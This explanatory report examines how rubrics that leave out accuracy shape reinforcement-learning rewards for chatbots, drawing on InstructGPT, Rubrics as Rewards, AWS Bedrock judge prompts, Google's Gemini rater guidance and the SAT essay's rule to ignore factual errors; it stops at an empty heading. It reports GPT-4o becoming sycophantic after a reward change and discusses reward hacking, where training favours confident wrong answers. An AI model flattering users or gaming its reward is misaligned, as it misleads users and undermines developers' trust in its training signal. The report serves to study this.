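# How narrowed evaluation rubrics shape which model behaviors get reinforced

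## How ratings turn into training rewards

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. During post-training, its developers shape how it answers people. Much of that work relies on ratings of the model's answers, which developers use to adjust the model so that well-rated answers become more likely. The ratings follow a rubric, which is a set of written instructions or a list of criteria. People who apply the rubric are called raters, and another language model that does so in their place is called a model judge.

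A narrowed rubric leaves out something that users want, which this report calls an excluded quality. For example, developers might tell raters to ignore whether an answer is true, or write a rubric that never mentions truth. The obvious worry is that excluded qualities will decay in training, because developers get what they rate. That worry depends on five linked claims, one of which is easy to overlook, and they are hard to assess without some knowledge of how the training works.

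### From a question to a rating

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat after reheating. It isn't, because bacteria can grow from spores in rice left at room temperature and may produce toxins that reheating does not remove, according to the UK Food Standards Agency's *Safe method* for rice. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *If you reheat food that was forgotten on the counter overnight* puts the limit for leaving perishable food out at two hours.

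A language model picks each word partly by chance, so it can answer the same question in different ways. Say it produces these two:

- Answer A is confident and wrong. Yes, the rice is fine: add a splash of water, heat it until it steams all the way through, stir halfway, and enjoy it, because the heat kills anything harmful.
- Answer B is plain and right. No, throw it away, because reheating does not remove the toxins.

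OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's developers rate responses according to one or more reward signals, then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This general method is called reinforcement learning, and the reward is the number it tries to raise. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, unlike in teaching by example, the model gets no particular response to copy, only information about which responses are better and which to avoid.

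The behaviors that training reinforces depend on where the reward comes from. There are two main methods of producing it, and each can leave out accuracy (whether the statements in an answer are correct) in a different way.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

The older method starts with people comparing answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

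People are too slow to rate every answer that training generates, so Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r$. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two answers matches the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

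If the reward model gives two answers the same score, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to pick either one. If answer A scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a rater would pick it is 73%. The reward model can then score as many new answers as the developers like without further human ratings.

A reward model learns what to score highly from raters' choices, without anyone specifying it directly. If raters consistently chose answers because they were correct, the model will tend to give higher scores to whatever it can detect that distinguishes correct answers. If their rubric left out accuracy, the model learns from whatever else influenced their choices. In either case, it predicts those choices imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6%.

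The same project used different rubrics for training and testing. When criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness in the training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Accuracy still counted during training, but less than helpfulness when the two conflicted.

### Rewards computed from a checklist

The newer method puts the rubric directly into the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a list of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, drawing on a reference answer. During training a model judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

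$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which all weights are equal and the reward is the fraction of criteria met.

A made-up checklist for the rice question shows what leaving out accuracy does to the two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A (wrong) | Answer B (right) |
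|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct | 5 | not met | met |
| Answers the question directly | 2 | met | met |
| Gives practical detail on handling the rice | 2 | met | not met |
| Has a warm tone | 1 | met | not met |
| **Reward with accuracy counted** | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| **Reward without accuracy** | | 5/5 = 1.0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The right answer scores higher when accuracy is on the list, but the wrong one, answer A, gets full marks when accuracy is removed. Answer A also scores higher if accuracy stays on the list but its weight drops from 5 to anything below 3. Something like this can happen by accident when a reward combines several signals. OpenAI believes it happened in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment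 was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Real checklists are usually more specific than the one in the table, so they can penalize some errors without a general accuracy criterion. One question in the medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues released is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. A top-weighted criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. The checklist has no general accuracy criterion, but an answer with the wrong dose still loses marks. Errors on points the checklist doesn't cover go unpenalized, and the checklists in that dataset average only 7.5 criteria per question.

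Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, which gave their best results overall. This method makes it easier for unlisted qualities to affect the score, since a judge that identifies the rice advice as dangerous could mark the whole answer down. With the formula, the danger can affect the score only by distorting the judge's verdict on a listed criterion.

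Checklists have moved from research into large-scale production. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the weighted sum as the basic form of a rubric reward and catalogues many variants. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has dropped the kind of reward model that InstructGPT used. It now uses rubric-guided training data, and the model being trained also acts as the judge (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

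In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. A judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. When they compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on medical questions, the cheap GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% of criteria and the larger GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. A better judge makes fewer mistakes but doesn't fill gaps in the rubric, so even a perfect judge would give answer A full marks on the shortened rice checklist.

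### From a reward to a changed model

Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o-mini judge them, and updated the model with group relative policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. It compares each answer's score with the group's average, then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers to the rice question resemble answer B and four resemble answer A. With accuracy counted, the average reward is 0.65. Right answers score 0.05 above it and wrong ones 0.15 below, so the update favours right answers. Without accuracy, the average falls to 0.55. Wrong answers then score 0.45 above it and right ones 0.15 below, so the update favours wrong answers. Each update is small, but training repeats it over thousands of prompts.

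Developers usually limit how far training moves the model. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, subtracted a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grew as the model's word choices departed from those of the starting model. Developers do this because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and optimising too hard for a proxy does damage. Optimisation pressure is how far training moves the model towards higher reward after any such limit is applied.

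The starting model also matters because an update can only favour answers that appear in the sample. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 updates without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. This kind of training mostly redistributes probability among answers the model can already give. But when Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour they had almost never shown before. A checklist also gives partial credit, so it may lead a model further from its starting habits than an all-or-nothing reward would.

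### The argument that an excluded quality declines

With the machinery in place, the worry about narrowed rubrics can take a definite form. For accuracy it runs:

1. The rubric leaves out accuracy.
2. Raters obey the rubric, so their ratings say little about accuracy.
3. The reward, which comes from those ratings, therefore does not count accuracy.
4. Among the answers that the model can give, those that earn more reward are less often accurate.
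5. So training lowers accuracy.

Step 5 does not follow from step 3 without step 4. The rice example seems to show otherwise only because its wrong answer is the detailed, friendly one. Writing it that way amounts to assuming step 4.

The effect on accuracy depends on which answers are good-natured and thorough. Suppose the rubric still omits accuracy and 12 of the 16 answers are still right, but now the right answers are the good-natured, thorough ones. They tell the user to throw the rice away, explain why, and advise chilling it within an hour and eating it within a day next time. The four wrong answers curtly say to reheat it. The right answers now earn 1.0 and the wrong ones 0.4, for an average of 0.85. The update therefore favours the right answers, and accuracy rises even though the rubric doesn't score it. If instead half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are thorough,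 training makes the model more thorough but leaves it right three times out of four.

Steps 1 to 3 hold in all three versions. The versions differ in how accuracy relates, among the model's own answers, to the things the rubric does count. Accuracy improves if accurate answers tend to score higher on those things and declines if they tend to score lower. You can't tell which will happen from the rubric alone, because the relation also depends on the model and on the questions people ask it.

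Step 2 fits the argument only if it means that raters do not let accuracy itself affect their ratings. The ratings may still rise or fall with accuracy because of something else, such as detail or confidence. If step 2 meant that ratings carry no information about accuracy, highly rated answers would be right just as often as poorly rated ones. Step 4 would then be false, because training can push accuracy down only if higher-rated answers tend to be less accurate.

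Not rewarding accuracy is different from penalising it. If answer B had reversed its verdict and told the user just as plainly to eat the rice, its reward under the narrowed rubric would still be 0.4. The original answer scored badly because it lacked detail and warmth, and a correct answer with both would have earned full marks. A rubric that penalised accuracy would lower the scores of correct answers, however well written. Training with a rubric that ignores accuracy can still produce a model that is thorough, friendly and correct, but it does not favour that model over one that is thorough, friendly and wrong.

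False claims also go unpenalised unless a criterion covers them. Mahmoud and colleagues allow for such criteria with negative weights, where an answer earns the credit by avoiding the fault. If the shortened rice checklist includes one with a weight of 5 against claiming that reheating makes the rice safe, the rewards return to 0.5 for answer A and 0.7 for answer B. But such criteria are rare in some training data. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in RubricHub, a widely used dataset, 90.2% of criteria require something to be present in the answer and 8.6% require something to be absent. When most criteria are of the first type, an extra sentence may earn credit and seldom loses any, even if it is false. Training can therefore reward longer answers, and if the added sentences are less reliable than the rest, step 4 holds.

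## Ways a rubric can leave a quality out

The argument that accuracy declines assumes a rubric that leaves accuracy out. A rubric's wording can be misleading about this, because some rubrics list accuracy as a criterion even though the raters can't check it. Leaving out a quality is also a fault only if the rubric's purpose requires measuring that quality. A spelling test, for example, isn't flawed because it leaves out arithmetic. Psychologists who study testing had terms for these issues long before chatbots existed.

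### Construct validity

In that vocabulary, a construct is the quality that a measurement is supposed to capture, such as mathematical knowledge or the quality of an answer. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct. The best-known account is by Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, who presented it in the chapter *Validity* (1989) and more briefly in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995).

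Messick names two main threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where an assessment is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct, the quality it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam that contains only algebra is an example. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something outside the construct. If a history test uses needlessly difficult prose, poor readers lose marks for history they know. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores, as when clues in a question let people answer correctly without the skill being tested. Messick holds that both threats are present in every assessment, so it is useful to ask how much of each a rubric has.

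Messick uses the word "score" broadly enough to include ratings of performances and products, so his ideas also apply to ratings of chatbot answers. The shortened rice checklist underrepresents the construct of answer quality because it gives no credit for correct advice. It is harder to say whether its point for warmth is irrelevant variance. Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious" and gives an example from schools. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but America's National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes it.

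An instruction to ignore factual errors can improve a score for tone, because counting accuracy would add construct-irrelevant variance. The same instruction can spoil a score for overall answer quality, which underrepresents that quality if it leaves accuracy out.

For this reason, Messick treats validity as a property of what scores mean rather than of the test. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, builds on the same idea by writing out the claims that lead from a test response to a conclusion or decision, then checking each one. Support for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of the score, and rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation behind it.

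Evidence that a rubric measures friendliness well supports interpreting its score as a measure of friendliness. Using the score as the entire reward requires the much more ambitious claim that raising it makes answers better. Kane holds that more ambitious claims need more support, and that negative consequences can make a use of a score unacceptable. On this view, a drop in accuracy during a training experiment would be evidence against using the rubric as the sole training target, even if the rubric measured friendliness perfectly.

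Some theorists would limit the word "validity" to what a score means and treat whether its use is justified as a separate question. Shepard (2016) disagrees, arguing that a test's purpose shapes its design from the start. Critics object that this makes validity too broad to be practical, but Shepard answers that Kane's method helps researchers set priorities. The dispute matters little for rubrics, because someone has to justify using the score before training on it, whatever that step is called.

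### Exclusion by instruction and by silence

Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lets customers use one language model to grade another. The AWS documentation page *Anthropic Claude 3.5 Haiku* gives the prompts used when that model is the judge. There are 12 kinds of score, and the prompt for scoring how well an answer follows instructions explicitly excludes other qualities. The judge has to check whether the answer respects the user's explicit instructions, such as a limit on length. The list of things the judge is "NOT to evaluate" starts with factual accuracy, followed by the quality of the writing and the response's appropriateness and effectiveness. The instruction to disregard correctness appears four times, which suggests that judges were expected to find errors hard to ignore.

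AWS sets accuracy aside in other prompts too. When rating completeness, the judge is told to focus on "completeness, not accuracy or truthfulness". For professional style, AWS tells the judge that a patently incorrect answer can still earn the top rating. For logical coherence, the judge is told to accept an answer's assumptions, true or not, and assess only what follows from them.

The relevance prompt contains no such instruction. The judge rates how much of the response bears on the question, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", and the prompt doesn't mention truth, which makes this a silent omission. The confident wrong answer about rice would probably get the top mark, because every sentence in it is about reheating rice. But a judge might reason that false information does nothing to answer the question and so isn't relevant. The prompt doesn't rule out that reading,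 so two judges could both follow it faithfully and give different marks.

This difference matters for the second step of the argument, that raters follow the rubric and keep accuracy out of their ratings. If the rubric explicitly tells raters to ignore accuracy, this step can fail only if they cannot or will not comply. When the rubric just doesn't mention accuracy, conscientious raters may still mark down a falsehood because it seems bad, and the reward then partly reflects accuracy. How much it does depends on the raters and on how the form collects their judgements.

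Silent omissions are also harder to find than explicit exclusions, which anyone can see by reading the rubric. To notice a silent omission, you need your own idea of what users want. A rubric can also mention a quality without assessing it. AWS's prompt for helpfulness includes a question about whether the response solves the task, and it mentions "dubious facts" once, as something a user might expect the model to deal with, but none of its questions is about whether the response is correct.

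### Judging support in place of truth

Rubrics can also replace a quality with a similar one that is easier to judge. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a model that supports its answers to questions with quotations from documents. Human raters assessed whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, but an answer can meet both criteria and still be false. The raters' judgements shaped GopherCite's training through a reward model.

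The substitution was reasonable because a rater who doesn't know whether old rice is safe can still check whether a quoted sentence supports the answer. The researchers also restricted the model's output so that every quotation matched the retrieved document word for word, which stopped it from inventing evidence. But the rater's two questions don't cover whether the document is right. If the model quoted a cooking forum post claiming that thorough steaming makes any rice safe, a careful rater could mark the wrong answer as plausible and supported.

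The effect of rewarding support instead of accuracy depends on the documents. If the library is reliable, supported answers will nearly always be true, so rewarding support will largely reward accuracy too. On the open web, a supported answer can be false, and training then favours any source that backs the answer, reliable or not.

AWS makes a similar substitution in its faithfulness score, which measures whether a response contradicts the material in the prompt. If the task doesn't require the response to stick to that material, the model may draw on its own knowledge, "even if its claims are not verifiable". A model asked about rice with no document attached could therefore give the dangerous answer and still count as faithful. Someone reading a results table could easily mistake "faithful" or "supported" for "true".

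### Leaving accuracy to another score

The instruction-following prompt leaves out accuracy because another of the 12 scores covers correctness. This makes the omission look less worrying. When the customer has supplied a reference answer, AWS tells the judge to decide correctness by that answer alone and to disregard style, presentation and language. A customer who reads both scores loses nothing and learns more than a single combined score could show.

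The arrangement protects accuracy only if the separate correctness score works. AWS has a second correctness prompt for customers who supply no reference answer, and it seems to contain an error. Under this prompt, a correct response should contain the same information as the reference response, but the template has slots only for the question and the response under test. The judge must therefore rely on what it already knows. That may be enough for the question about rice, but it is less reliable when the judge shares the other model's mistake.

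In training, the accuracy score must also be part of the reward. Suppose a user asks about the rice and wants the reply in two sentences. Suppose also that a developer uses the plain average of several Bedrock scores, each rescaled from 0 to 1, as the reward, though AWS doesn't propose this. Under AWS's rules, a purely evasive reply counts as faithful and as following the instructions. AWS's example of such a reply, "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question", also counts as having excellent readability. A right answer that includes a technical term might get only the second-best mark for readability.

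| Score | Right answer with a technical term | Simply worded wrong answer | Refusal to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Readability | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average without correctness** | **0.92** | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| **Average with correctness** | **0.94** | **0.75** | **0.75** |

Without the correctness score, the right answer comes last and the refusal ties with the dangerous advice. This can happen even if the three remaining scores are accurate, because a refusal is easy to read and contradicts nothing. The refusal would probably get lower marks on AWS's completeness and helpfulness scores, but a simple and thorough wrong answer might do well on completeness, whose judge must not consider accuracy. Kane's distinction applies here, since each score can be a sound measure of what its label names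 even though their average makes a bad reward.

### Asking for accuracy from raters who cannot check it

A rubric can list accuracy and still yield little information about it if raters lack the time or knowledge to check. A dispute at Google in December 2024 illustrates this risk. Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, were assessing answers from Google's Gemini model for factors such as truthfulness, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. Their guidelines had told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing internal guidance seen by the news site TechCrunch, reports that contractors were later told not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but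 to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise.

Contractors could still skip a prompt if it was missing much of the information or had harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping hadn't been to increase accuracy "by giving it to someone better".

In a statement to TechCrunch, Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also give valuable feedback on style, format and other factors (Android Authority, *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*, 2024). She said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help Google measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

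The reply is partly convincing. Someone who knows no cardiology can still tell whether an answer about heart drugs is well organised, and the note would let Google discount the rest of the rating. If the ratings don't feed into training, the case concerns how Google measured Gemini more than what it rewarded. But the word "directly" doesn't rule out indirect influence. A developer who uses aggregate ratings to choose between two versions of a model still selects for the qualities the raters could judge.

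Google also did not explain in its reply who would check the parts that a rater did not understand. It pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) it had released that week. But that benchmark checks whether answers are accurate "with respect to given inputs". Like GopherCite's raters, it judges whether a source supports the answer, so it would not catch an error in the source itself.

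If raters cannot answer a question about truthfulness and leave it blank, the effect is the same as a silent omission. If they guess from how confident or fluent the answer sounds, the rating is arguably worse than no rating, because a score labelled "truthfulness" then measures how the answer sounds. In Messick's terms, the score would both leave out what it should measure and include something irrelevant. The news reports give no figures on how often Gemini's raters did either.

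Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of expertise. "Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'", in *Popular Science*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the people who rated Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Their work was meant to improve Bard's accuracy and consistency, but they reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour to review answers "at breakneck speeds". A rater in a hurry can judge an answer's tone in one reading but may not have time to look up a drug dose.

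### Fiction, tone and translation

Whether a rubric is narrowed depends on what users want from the response. Someone who asks for a story about a chef whose week-old rice grants wishes doesn't want food-safety advice. A rubric for such stories can leave out factual accuracy without being narrowed, but it would be narrowed if it left out whether the plot makes sense. Some fiction does need to be accurate, so genre alone can't determine what a rubric should include. Readers of a historical novel may care about the dates, and a parent who wants a bedtime story that teaches a child about germs needs the facts about germs to be right.

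A rubric that rates only tone is harder to classify, because whether it is narrowed depends on how the ratings are used. Suppose a company pays raters to judge how polite its customer-service replies are. If it uses the ratings to compare the politeness of two chatbots, the rubric covers everything it needs to. If it trains a chatbot on those ratings alone, the rubric is narrowed, since customers also want their problems solved. If the company adds a working score for correctness to the reward, training covers both qualities, even though they are scored separately.

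In translation, "accuracy" can take on a different meaning. Suppose raters see only the English version of a medicine leaflet and judge how natural it sounds. If "do not take with alcohol" has been translated as "take with alcohol", the sentence still reads well and gets full marks. Fluency alone clearly underrepresents the construct of translation quality, because it leaves out fidelity to the original. Fidelity is different from truth, since a good translation of a false claim is also false, and a translator who silently corrects the author has made a mistake. Agreement with a source, which was a stand-in for truth in GopherCite's answers, is a large part of what the user asks for in a translation. A rater who took marks off for the author's errors would therefore be adding construct-irrelevant variance.

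### Why developers narrow rubrics

One reason to narrow a rubric is to diagnose problems. If a model's overall rating drops, a developer cannot tell whether the model has become ruder, vaguer or more often wrong. Separate scores help the developer find the problem. AWS instructs its judge of logical coherence to penalise flawed reasoning even when the final answer is correct, which exposes faults that a correct answer could otherwise hide. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), recommends that benchmarks measure a phenomenon's components separately where they are distinct. Its checklist also recommends that designers acknowledge any aspects they have excluded.

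Narrow questions should also make it easier for raters to agree. Two people can both notice that an answer is charming and wrong, yet disagree about its overall quality because they weigh charm and error differently. Even specialists find broad judgements difficult. When two expert reviewers on Bean and colleagues' team examined the same random sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They were classifying benchmarks by a detailed scheme rather than rating chatbot answers, but the result gives some idea of how far a written scheme can get people to agree.

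However, high agreement is weak evidence of validity. Raters who all disregard truth could agree perfectly that the dangerous rice answer deserves full marks. Agreement is also much easier to calculate than validity. A team that revises its rubric until raters agree may therefore drop the questions that took the most judgement, possibly including whether the answer is right.

Another reason to narrow a rubric is to save work. To check a factual claim, a rater needs time for research or a developer needs to find an expert. GopherCite's quotations reduced this work by putting the evidence in front of the rater. Google's old skip rule presumably added to it, since someone else had to take each skipped prompt or it went unrated. All three motives can justify a narrow measurement. They are much weaker reasons for making that measurement the whole reward, because the developer then doesn't know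 what happens to the rest of the answer.

### What reviews of benchmarks found

If a reward leaves out accuracy, developers depend on separate tests to reveal any drift in accuracy, and those tests have validity problems too. Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and filtered them by keyword, then with a language model, and then by hand. Almost all the articles they reviewed had a weakness in at least one area: what the benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring, or the conclusions drawn from its results.

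Many of the weaknesses concerned definitions. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues often found contested definitions among benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), and they give "harmlessness" as an example. Without a settled definition, it is hard to say whether a benchmark has left something out. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what its name suggested.

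The benchmarks' scoring methods have the opposite bias to a rubric that ignores truth. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a known answer, while 17% used a model judge and 13% used human ratings. Exact matching gives no credit for charm, so it is good at detecting a loss of accuracy on questions with short, settled answers, but it is of little use for judging a page of medical advice. The choice of questions can restrict a test further. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

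Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model scores a point lower after training, readers often cannot tell whether its accuracy has fallen or the difference is noise. The review covers published academic benchmarks, so developers' internal tests may be better or worse.

Kearns (2025), who co-wrote the review, has since tried to measure the problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The paper examines whether statistical methods can recover a model's underlying abilities from its scores on many benchmarks, much as psychologists infer mental abilities from batteries of tests. Applied to language models, the psychologists' method tends to produce an "ability" that mostly tracks model size. Kearns's alternative treats size as an influence on abilities and allows for error in the scores.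 It fitted the data better than the psychologists' method and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method from computer science.

A score on a benchmark labeled as a test of reasoning or knowledge can therefore reflect the model's size. Testing one model before and after training avoids this confusion, because this kind of training doesn't change its size. But if a small model was rewarded for accuracy and a large one was not, the large model could still score higher on accuracy for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

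## The SAT essay, whose scorers were told to disregard factual errors

The SAT is an American college admissions test run by the College Board. In March 2005 the Board added a 25-minute essay in which students argued a position on a broad question. It told scorers to ignore factual errors. The rule was public, so the case shows how people respond when they know that accuracy doesn't affect the score.

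### The rule and the reasons for it

Two trained scorers each gave an essay from 1 to 6 points, for a maximum total of 12. If they differed by more than one point, an expert decided the score. Scorers judged the essay as a whole, according to *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* by the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw. They were supposed to consider the writer's reasoning, organisation and language, and whether the evidence was appropriate, but not whether it was true.

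The Board's official guide told scorers to let factual errors pass. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, a *New York Times* column (Winerip, 2005), quotes the guide: "You are scoring the writing, and not the correctness of facts." A student might write that the American Revolution began in 1842 (it began in 1775), or that *Anna Karenina* was a play by the French author Joseph Conrad (it is a novel by the Russian Leo Tolstoy).

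College Board officials told Winerip that the rule was a necessary accommodation on a short, high-pressure test. Ed Hardin, a test specialist at the Board, said that anxious students write badly and that the Board didn't want a missing date to stop them. Students had no reference books to look one up in. An SAT scorer who blogs as writewaypro (2013) adds in *The writing test* that the questions could not presume knowledge of any particular subject, so students could not lose marks for lacking it.

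These are good reasons if the score is only a measure of writing skill. Taking off marks for a wrong date would have favoured students who knew more history over equally good writers who knew less. But the Board had also promoted the essay as a way to make schools teach writing better, and for that purpose, ignoring factual errors is harder to defend. Anne Ruggles Gere, who oversaw first-year writing at the University of Michigan, told Malady in *The SAT writing test teaches students how not to write* that it gave students "a very strange notion of what good writing might be". If good writing includes getting facts right, the score measured only part of it, a flaw called construct underrepresentation.

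### Length and scores

The essay's best-known critic was Les Perelman, then a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2005 he counted the words in all 54 graded sample essays that the Board had made public: 15 from a book for high schools, 23 from the Board's website and 16 used to train scorers. The shortest, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman told Winerip that anyone who graded them by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time.

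Perelman also noticed factual errors even in the best essays. One student earned a 6 after writing that the American Civil War began with two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The bombardment took place in early 1861 and involved about 4,000 shot and shells.

The Board's researchers, Kobrin and colleagues, found a weaker link between length and scores in a much larger sample of 2,820 essays from the first three rounds of the new test. The correlation between word count and score was 0.62, and length accounted for 39% of the variation in scores. One essay of only 220 words got 11 out of 12. Perelman's samples probably exaggerated the link, since the Board had picked them to illustrate the different scores. Its officials admitted to Winerip that they should have released some good short essays as well.

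Neither analysis shows that length itself earned points. Scorers were supposed to reward a well-developed argument, and Kobrin and colleagues point out that writers need some space to develop one. To separate length from development, they suggest writing essays on the same topic with the same examples, varying only the length, and having them scored in the usual way.

An invented example adds as much length to an essay as a true one. When Winerip asked how to prepare for the test, Perelman advised writing as much as possible and including "lots of facts, even if they're made up". He added that this was the opposite of what he wanted to teach.

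### Training scorers to let errors pass

Some scorers found the rule hard to follow. Karin Klein, an editorial writer, persuaded the Board and its scoring contractor, Pearson, to train her, and described the experience in the Los Angeles Times' *How I Gamed the SAT*. She kept forgetting that students were allowed to write things with no factual basis. While grading an essay on whether secrecy is good or bad, she balked at a preposterous claim, and her score was marked wrong.

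To qualify, trainees had to score three sets of ten essays. Their scores had to be within one point of the official score on 90% of the essays, and match it exactly on half of at least one set. A trainee who persistently took off marks for falsehoods would risk failing. But Klein passed partly by hedging: if an essay seemed to deserve at least a 4, she often gave it a 5, which would be within a point of an official score of 4, 5 or 6. So trainees could pass without scoring essays as the guide intended.

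Klein's account covers only training, so it doesn't show how often working scorers penalised errors. Scorers had little time to look for errors, since the Board told them to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it. writewaypro was annoyed to read that Einstein invented the lightbulb, but defended the rule to disregard factual errors and considered truth irrelevant to the score.

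### What coaches told students

Perelman later tested his advice on 16 students who were retaking the SAT after mediocre essay scores. Balf (2014) reports in *The Story Behind the SAT Overhaul* that Perelman told them to include details without worrying about whether they were true, and encouraged them to use fancy words such as "plethora" and a few memorised quotations, relevant or not. By Perelman's account, 15 of the 16 then scored above the 90th percentile on the essay.

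The result is striking, but there was no comparison group, and people who retake a test after a poor score often improve anyway. The students also learned several tricks at once, so permission to invent facts may have contributed a lot to their scores or almost nothing.

A test-preparation coach isolated the effect of false facts somewhat better. *In Praise of Folly* (Applerouth, 2009) recounts how the coach took the SAT six times between March 2005 and May 2009 and put increasingly gross errors into the essays. In an early essay, the psychologist Albert Ellis was a nuclear physicist on the Manhattan Project. In a later one, Picasso's *Guernica* depicted a Belgian civil war in 1847. In the last, John F. Kennedy led the Saxons in an invasion of Lilliput, and Barack Obama met Winston Churchill in jail while fighting for Basque independence. All three essays got 12 out of 12, as did one with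 almost no factual errors. These results come from one practised adult writer, but they are what you would expect if scorers neither rewarded nor punished accuracy.

Whether such a rule leads students to write more falsehoods depends on whether inventing things raises their scores in other ways. The coaches disagreed about this. Perelman told Malady that "trying to be true will hold you back", because students waste time trying to remember a suitable event. Applerouth found it harder to make up a whole essay than to draw on real events, and advised students to use real evidence when they had it and to fudge a name, date or figure only if they couldn't remember it. If Applerouth was right, most of the content would stay true and the errors would be in the details.

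*SAT Essay Scoring*, a guide from the test-preparation company PrepScholar, also told students that they could change the whole plot of *Animal Farm* if the new version logically supported their thesis. Kaplan, America's largest test-preparation company, did not teach such tricks, according to Malady. But its director of SAT programmes acknowledged that showing you could write at college level did not necessarily depend on knowing the facts.

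So scorers did not penalize false claims, and coaches noticed this and told their students. How much accuracy fell as a result is unknown, because none of these accounts includes yearly error counts or an estimate of how many students followed the advice. Some errors would have appeared under any rule. The essay about Fort Sumter was among the samples available within weeks of the first test, before coaches had much chance to adapt, so its wrong date was probably an honest mistake.

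There is even less evidence about whether the habit outlasted the test. Perelman told Malady that students kept making things up in college placement tests because they assumed it worked. writewaypro disagreed that the SAT had so much influence, saying high school teachers still held students to their own standards. Both were giving impressions from their own work.

### Score inflation

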